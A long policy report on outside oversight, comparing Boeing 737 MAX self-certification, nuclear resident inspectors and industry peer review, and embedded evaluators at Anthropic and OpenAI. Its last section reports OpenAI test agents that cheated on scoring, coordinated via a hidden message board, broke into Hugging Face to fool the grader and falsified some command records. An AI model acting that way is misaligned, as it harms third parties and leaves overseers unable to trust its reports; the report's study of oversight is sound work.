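In the United States, aircraft manufacturers' own employees do most of the work of certifying new designs on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners certified this way crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that Boeing had made much more powerful a year before the FAA approved the aircraft.

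### Company staff who act for the regulator

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to confirm it. The law lets the FAA delegate that confirmation. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, created in 2005, a company can set up a unit of its own employees to make findings on the FAA's behalf.

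The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, explains why the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries also delegate. The FAA was meant to delegate routine, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

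Boeing employs the members of its ODA unit, so the unit is not a third party. The EU's notified bodies are at least separate companies. Unlike many outside auditors, the unit's members have daily access to the engineering work and the authority to make findings that count legally as the FAA's. But in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

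### How MCAS gained power

The 737 MAX is an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When MCAS detected that the nose was too high, it automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

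MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

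About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House investigators could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

Boeing had already designed a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

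### The assumptions about pilots

MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the system might push the nose down when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat this as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already trained for, and cut the power to the stabiliser motor within the roughly four seconds that FAA guidance allowed. Boeing therefore concluded that the failure would not be catastrophic and that MCAS did not need a second sensor.

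Boeing's own tests gave reason to doubt this. In a 2012 simulator test, one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should classify the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it in time, but Boeing kept the lower classification.

A real sensor failure was also more confusing than a runaway stabiliser because it set off several warnings at once, some of them about speed and altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with the combination. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times.

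Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS sound minor. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, it promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing representative who was supposed to act for the FAA approved the plan.

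### What the FAA was not told

The House committee found no evidence that anyone gave the FAA the ten-second result. At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the result, which appeared in six versions of an internal document, but no rule required them to pass it on. Boeing also did not update its certification plans to describe the more powerful MCAS. Another representative knew that a light meant to warn when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, and agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

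Boeing disputes that it hid MCAS. It says its staff told the FAA about the system many times, called it new, and explained that it now worked at low speed. FAA staff were also present at test flights of the expanded version. This is probably true, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information reached separate FAA teams in fragments, so nobody could easily see the whole system.

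Meanwhile, the FAA increased the number of certification plans it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. At first, the agency kept approval of the two main safety assessments that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the other, which needed corrections, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft that March. The agency did not fully understand how MCAS had changed when it decided which work was safe to delegate.

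### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted, refurbished sensor. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They did, and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention using the switches.

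The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the crew tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing 189 people. Twelve days later, Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after regulators in China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

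Some critics blamed the airlines and the crews. Lion Air's maintenance was questionable, but the captain of its flight that crashed had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and the crew that survived the same problem had needed a third person to solve it.

### Where an outside reviewer could have stepped in

Suppose an independent reviewer had been able to read every document at Boeing, watch the tests and question the engineers.

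| Event | Could the reviewer have caught the problem? |
|---|---|
| 2012: a test pilot takes more than ten seconds to react | Yes, but only by questioning the FAA's own four-second guidance |
| 2013: employees agree to play down MCAS | Yes, from internal minutes or interviews, but not from the papers Boeing sent to the FAA |
| 2015: MCAS still relies on one sensor | Yes, from the design documents |
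| March 2016: Boeing expands MCAS | Only if the review was still under way or had to be repeated |
| June 2016: MCAS repeatedly works against a test pilot | Yes, from the flight-test records |
| October 2018: an airline fits a faulty sensor, and a crew leaves its solution out of the log | No, because a design review does not cover an airline's repairs and records |

A reviewer would have had the best chance to catch the problem in the year between the redesign and certification, when they could have considered the extra power, the single sensor, the test pilot's slow response and the test flight together. A reviewer who signed off the design in 2015 and did no further review would have approved a much weaker system than the one on the planes that crashed.

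Even in that year, an auditor would have needed to read more than the formal safety assessment. After the first crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from that document. The findings would also have depended on the audit criteria. A draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An auditor who was asked only whether Boeing had followed the rules could honestly have said yes, but it would have been more useful to ask whether one broken sensor could bring down the aircraft.

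The 737 MAX's certification suffered less from a lack of expertise than from a failure to report concerns to the regulator. In December 2015, one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the same engineer raised concerns about faulty readings after the June 2016 test flight. Colleagues decided that pilots could manage, and the engineer did not tell the FAA. An outsider might never have thought of the question, but a duty to report unresolved concerns to the FAA would have put it in front of someone with no stake in the delivery schedule. That duty could apply to company staff as well as outside auditors.

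The repair of MCAS gives some evidence of what fresh reviewers can do. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes a review by experts who do not normally certify the product under review. They set 11 tasks to be completed before the aircraft could return to service, including explaining an error in a fault tree (a diagram of how separate failures can combine) for a runaway stabiliser at low altitude. These experts knew where to look because of two crashes, an advantage nobody had in 2016.

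A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that, during the re-examination, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An outside reviewer would therefore need to run such tests, or at least choose and brief the pilots, instead of watching the company do it.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new member of a company's ODA unit, and the company may not interfere with their work for the agency. These provisions address the missing test result and the pressure on Boeing's representatives. In 2021, the inspector general was still unsure whether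 the FAA could spot the next serious problem inside Boeing's unit, and made 14 recommendations, all of which the agency accepted.

The next major failure was in manufacturing rather than design. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. NTSB investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers had removed the panel during a repair without recording it, so checking the paperwork would not have revealed the problem. The FAA spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, and reported multiple apparent breaches of quality-control rules. It also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026).

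Delegation does not explain why the aircraft left the factory without those bolts. Each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, separate from the approval of the design, and the FAA had taken back responsibility for issuing these for the MAX in 2019. A government inspector's final check also missed the problem. By then the cabin's interior panels hid the place where the bolts should have been, so an inspector would have had to check while the work was going on.

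### Where delegation stands in 2026

Boeing has regained much of its authority. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in 2022, instead of the five Boeing wanted, and for another three in 2025, according to Air Freight News. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) compared the findings over eight months, judged them similar, and let Boeing issue all of these certificates again from July 20, 2026.

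Alternating weeks between Boeing's staff and the FAA's was a sensible test, and a regulator could copy it elsewhere. It would probably have shown whether Boeing's staff were plainly more lenient. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and the two sides' results would also match if both missed the same hidden defects.

For new designs, the FAA has kept more of the difficult work. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (how crews are likely to behave) (FAA, 2026). That is closer to the original idea of delegation, in which the agency keeps the work where mistakes could cause a disaster. The approval took almost a decade, partly because Boeing had to redesign an engine anti-ice system.

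### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation point to the safety record of US commercial aviation. By the FAA's figures from 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in this record but takes no position on whether delegation is desirable in general.

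The record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation improves safety, because pilot training, air traffic control and aircraft technology also changed over those years. The US figures also exclude both MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

The staffing argument is stronger. The FAA would need far more engineers to do all the certification work itself, and many of those who best understand a new flight-control system already work for the company that built it. Frontier AI has the same problem. But the FAA still needs enough experts to decide what to delegate and to notice when a delegated item has become dangerous. The international review quoted by Insurance Journal (2019) found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the MAX. Outside auditors could add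 capacity, but a regulator that cannot supervise a manufacturer's staff may also struggle to supervise auditors.

### When a change needs a new review

MCAS followed fixed rules and was far simpler than an AI agent, but like an agent, it acted without asking anyone first. The same sequence could easily happen with the agent that renews prescriptions. Suppose an auditor approves it partly because it can only repeat a doctor's existing dose for 30 days, so a mistake is likely to be small and a doctor will soon have a chance to catch it. The company later lets the agent adjust doses and prescribe for 90 days. The audit report is still accurate about the old agent, but its reasons for approval no longer apply to the new one.

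A law requiring audits of AI agents needs a rule for when an audit must be repeated, and the company should not be the only judge of whether a change is important. Boeing, for example, had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in having MCAS treated as a minor change. It would be safer to tie the rule to facts an outsider can check, such as which actions the agent may take, within what limits, and whether a person must approve them first.

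Small changes can also add up. The FAA's rule for modified aircraft requires a new assessment of the parts a change affects, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills has a limit of $500 per payment, and the law requires a new audit for any increase above 25%. The company could raise the limit by 20% five times and reach $1,244 without an audit. Measuring each increase from the last audited limit would trigger an audit at the second increase, to $720.

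The reviewers recommended assessing every change in the context of the whole aircraft, with more work for changes that have a larger effect. This would keep costs down for agents too, since correcting a spelling mistake in a patient message doesn't need the same review as letting an agent change a dose. But unlike MCAS, an agent can become more capable through a new model, without any change to its formal permissions. The payment agent might keep its $500 limit and learn to split a $5,000 bill into ten payments, and a rule based only on permissions would miss this.

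## Nuclear plants: resident inspectors and industry peer review

Every US nuclear power plant has at least two government inspectors who work there full time. Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' owners created and pay for, also visit regularly and give each plant a confidential grade. The inspectors check whether a plant obeys the law, while INPO judges it against stricter standards that the industry sets for itself. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, damage that neither the inspectors nor INPO had caught.

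### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors and can shut them down. It first placed inspectors at plants in a 1974 trial, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and NRC (1997) dates the full programme to 1978. NRC policy is generally to assign two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. The country has about 55 sites, so just over a hundred inspectors can cover all of them.

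Once resident inspectors have met the security and radiation requirements, federal rules give them the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees. The company must give them a free office and let them inspect its records. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Hiding evidence before a visit, as the implant maker PIP did, would be much harder with an inspector based on site.

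Plants pay for NRC inspections but don't choose their inspectors. The NRC bills each plant for the hours inspectors work there, and operators also pay annual fees. As in the Gujarat experiment, a company that dislikes the findings cannot hire a more lenient inspector.

### The risk of growing too close

An inspector who spends years at one plant learns its equipment well but may grow too close to its staff. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, raised this concern in an early report on the programme. The NRC planned to move inspectors at least every five years but had held off, because a move would cost each inspector an average of $7,700 and many might resign. GAO preferred to encourage moves without requiring them, and to rely more on other checks.

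The NRC adopted a five-year limit on inspectors' postings, then extended it to seven. In September 2025 it approved ten years because it was struggling to fill the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). One commissioner also gave recruitment as the reason for supporting the change (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). That is a practical reason for longer postings, but it does not show that inspectors stay objective for ten years.

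NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also sets out safeguards during a posting. Inspectors spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and managers assess their objectivity in an annual review. Hostility to a company counts as a lack of objectivity, as does favouritism. Inspectors must disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees (NRC (2022)).

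It is hard to tell whether these safeguards work. The NRC's measure "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" got the worst rating, red, for 2025. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, blames that year's government shutdown and expects the rating to recover. But the measure tracks inspectors' time at other plants, which is only a rough guide to whether they have become too friendly at their own plant. The agency could learn more by checking whether new inspectors often report old problems that their predecessors left out. If they do, the predecessors had probably become too lenient or stopped noticing.

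### Inspection depends on the government of the day

The government can reduce what inspectors do, even though a plant cannot dismiss them. In March 2026, the NRC voted for a leaner inspection programme. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, the new programme cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The two resident inspectors will stay, but the NRC will do some inspections remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

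The NRC argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of staff time and found very little. Weighing findings against staff time is a reasonable way to set priorities, but an inspection that finds nothing may still be useful if expecting it keeps plant operators careful. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated how its many reforms together affect safety and independent oversight. The NRC also lost about 500 staff, net, between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement (GAO's *Nuclear Power*).

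Government inspectors therefore don't need to please a client, but they do depend on politicians and budgets. An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness, and would also have to compete for staff with private companies that pay extremely well.

### Grades from people who run other plants

The industry founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor's fuel. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial US nuclear plant has remained a member. In its chapter of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports that it has 22 members, about 375 staff (including people on loan from the industry) and a budget of roughly $110 million, mainly from members' dues.

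A full peer review has traditionally involved 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other plants. They examine operations, maintenance, training and management, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. Smaller teams visit midway between full reviews, so each plant gets a visit about every two years. INPO also monitors each plant's data between visits. It scores each plant from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive.

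INPO keeps its reports from the public because it thinks plant staff would otherwise be less frank. Members may not share them outside the company and should avoid using them in lawsuits. There are two exceptions to this confidentiality. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules and the company does not report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. INPO also gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the plant owners' collective insurer, and a plant's results affect what the owner pays for insurance.

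If a company refuses to fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and, if necessary, its board. INPO can eventually suspend the company's membership, but it has no legal power to close a plant.

### Why chief executives listened

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained INPO's influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant in the country. A well-run company therefore had a strong interest in what happened at the worst-run one. Rees described meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each company's plant scores, which the public never saw.

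This pressure evidently lasted. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, attributed INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives. Attendance at the meeting on INPO's evaluations was mandatory. Morris always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

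Rees also argued that peer pressure needed a regulator's backing. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant's management without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The shutdown gave INPO's criticism much more force, so the case is poor evidence that an industry can police itself without a regulator.

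### Better performance, but no comparison group

US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, safety systems have become more reliable, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates are close to record lows. However, sudden reactor shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO says its goal of halving the number of serious events from the 2021 level is proving difficult.

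Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the improvement to credit to INPO or the NRC. All US operators belong to INPO and all their plants have resident inspectors, so there is no control group like the one in Gujarat. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, some poor performers closed, and competition in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. INPO was also assessing its own success. Still, Rees's explanation is plausible, and the two systems probably helped.

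High output can also hide a safety problem. Davis-Besse was generating power until the shutdown in which workers found the hole.

### What everyone missed at Davis-Besse

The water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The lid of the reactor vessel is carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through it. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak out, turn to steam and leave behind acid that can corrode the steel.

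In March 2002, a cracked nozzle on the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant tipped sideways while workers were repairing it. The thick steel around the nozzle should have held it in place, but the workers found a cavity of about 20 to 30 square inches that went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only the lining, which was not designed for the job, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary, the discovery happened by chance.

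The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) concluded that the damage was preventable. The industry had told the NRC in 1993 that routine inspections would find this kind of corrosion long before it became dangerous, and the NRC agreed without independently checking some key assumptions. Tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could remove about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, it could eat through the lid in 20 months, which was less than the roughly two years between Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdowns. Some NRC staff knew the test results, but many did not.

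In the spring of 2000, the plant's senior resident inspector also learned of boric acid deposits on the lid, but did not tell a supervisor or investigate further. The NRC and the industry generally regarded such deposits as a nuisance that could hide a leak, and did not expect dry acid crystals to do much damage. The regional office was also short of staff and busy with plants it considered more troubled. The task force does not attribute the inspector's inaction to friendship with plant staff. Moving the inspector sooner might have brought in someone with a fresh view of the plant, but the replacement would have inherited the same assumption about the deposits.

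The NRC came close to forcing an earlier inspection. After another plant found dangerous nozzle cracks in 2001, the agency asked the most vulnerable plants to check their nozzles by December 31. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, but then let the plant run until February 16 in return for extra precautions. Nobody at the agency knew about the cavity, but it took a risk by allowing those extra weeks when nobody had properly examined the reactor's nozzles.

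INPO's reviews had not led the company to find the corrosion either. Because its reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether its reviewers missed the warning signs or raised them without success. In 2003, INPO began special reviews of leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems. The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two (NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*). The plant stayed shut until 2004. The follow-up included 20 independent assessments by outside organisations, and the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed its organisational problems.

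### Would this work for AI developers?

Four conditions helped make the nuclear system possible. The companies that develop the most advanced AI meet some of them, but the many businesses that use agents meet fewer.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI developers | Deployers of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few sites | About 55 | A small number of companies | Potentially many thousands |
| Slow technology | Reactors run for decades | New models can arrive within months | A supplier can change the agent at any time |
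| A regulator that can stop operations | The NRC can order a shutdown | The EU can restrict a model's sale; Illinois's audit law has no such power | Varies by industry |
| Shared liability | Owners of all reactors help pay for a major accident at any one | No common fund | No common fund |

Resident inspection looks feasible at AI developers. Two inspectors at each of ten companies would be 20 people, about half as many as the EU's AI Office was adding in the summer of 2026. They would need access to internal models, agents' logs and staff discussions, because walking around an office would reveal little. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, they would not need the company's permission to stay.

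AI developers might release several generations of models during a two-year review cycle like INPO's, which makes such a cycle less suitable for AI and strengthens the case for on-site inspectors. But Davis-Besse shows that having inspectors on site is not enough. An AI inspector who saw agents repeatedly probing the limits of their test environment might accept the staff's explanation that this was normal. Inspectors should have to report unexplained behaviour to a central team that can compare it with incidents at other companies.

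Peer review is harder to copy. Reactor owners share the cost of a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. AI developers might all face tougher rules after one company's disaster, but the others might also win that company's customers. They also have more to hide from each other, because a visiting reviewer could learn how a rival trains its next model.

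A narrower version of peer review could still work. Staff from several developers could review how another company contains and monitors its agents, without seeing its training methods. The Frontier Model Forum might be able to organise this, but it would need the authority to grade its members and a regulator to back it up. Lawmakers could also give developers the shared interest they lack by making them pay into a common compensation fund.

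### Sharing incidents among clinics and banks

A government could station inspectors at the few companies that supply prescription agents and send others on unannounced visits to clinics, since it could not put two inspectors in every clinic that uses an agent. Clinics also have less reason than reactor owners to police one another, because a wrong dose at one would rarely put the others at risk of closure.

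Organisations that use the same agent have an interest in learning about its faults. Nuclear plant operators share this kind of information through INPO. They must report the most urgent events within six INPO business days, and INPO analyses the reports and warns the rest of the industry. Members must act on its most serious warnings, and INPO checks their response when it visits.

Suppose one clinic finds that its agent renewed an old dose because the pharmacy network had returned an outdated record. A report within six business days could lead hundreds of other clinics to check for the same fault, but someone would have to make sure they did. Nuclear plants had reported leaks and acid corrosion for decades before 2002, and Davis-Besse itself had at least two earlier cases in which acid did far more damage than expected.

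## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that staff from outside organisations would work on the companies' premises and study how their most powerful agents behave. These embedded evaluators are the closest existing equivalent to outside auditors of such agents. They can see much more than ordinary outside testers, but unlike the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, they need the company's permission to be there. OpenAI had already let three outsiders make a shorter visit that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

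### The Hugging Face investigation

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Each agent had to obtain a secret code, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a target program. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but by the afternoon of July 11 about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

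OpenAI brought in two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent a total of six days at the company. OpenAI's staff answered their questions, collected data they asked for and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, the records of what each agent did. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same name, puts the number at about 1,300 and says the transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do next. METR and Redwood took no payment.

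The trouble usually began with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. Agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and set up a message board there. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours they had found a general way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject any unearned flag, so they put much of their later effort into making the cheating look legitimate.

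One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% would suggest organised work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scoring software worked so that the agents could trick it, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. Hiding the answers better would therefore probably not have stopped agents that already had their flags and were trying to get them accepted. The agents also recognised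 in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the board at the time still joined in.

These conclusions about motive depend on how well the written reasoning reflects what drove the agents. A model's explanation can be plausible without being true, as Reed and colleagues warn, but these agents wrote their reasoning while they worked, before anyone asked them to explain their actions. They also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although they were very interested in disguising their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the record of a command differ from what they ran. All the cases the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests, but an auditor who relied on such transcripts would still need some other record to check them against.

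### What the investigators could not check

The agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. According to Greenblatt, it did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how well the company investigated it, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, but OpenAI has disclosed that its agents were already using similar boards during training in May, and that the break-in to the company's own systems continued after July 13.

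A regulator would probably want to know first whether OpenAI's staff could have noticed the boards in May and prevented the July attack. The investigators had no agreement to look into that. They did not see OpenAI's technical report on the incident before it came out, and did not check its claims. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from the investigators' report, although they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

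For these reasons, the work was an investigation rather than an audit. It had no stated criteria for OpenAI to meet and ended without an opinion on whether its controls were adequate. The NTSB, by comparison, does not need an aircraft manufacturer to agree to its questions after a crash.

### Why evaluators wanted to be inside

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI (2026) describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release and has since deactivated, so outside testers would not have received it.

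Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. A tester who can examine only the finished model cannot tell whether the company monitors every agent its staff use, or what happens when someone sees alarming behaviour.

METR had tried a broader approach in early 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and approved what METR could disclose. After the July attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

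In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Anthropic has given the team's six members equipment and office space. They can use almost the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

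Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. It says it made the arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of the material would help criminals or competitors. METR's staff can read that material and tell the public what they conclude.

The new terms give METR more freedom than before. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had to rely on Anthropic's internal report alone, and the company could veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has no veto over the embedded team's reports, and Boero (2026) notes in the title of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company will not be able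 to silence the evaluators.

Anthropic can still remove much of the evidence from a published report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described a power to redact "certain sensitive findings", but for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

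That table helps readers see where the argument has gaps, but it does not let another expert check the argument. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator might have reached another conclusion from the same files. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which partly disagreed with Anthropic. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that the evaluators can contradict Anthropic in public, though the disagreement was mild and did not require Anthropic to stop or delay anything.

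### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on November 16, a month after Anthropic's announcement and six weeks before the White House accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. Each has a separate project, concentrating on models during training and use inside the company. None of the projects would examine how a clinic uses a prescription agent built on one of OpenAI's models.

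Apollo Research has the project that comes closest to an audit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. OpenAI's text, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out four claims for the team to assess:

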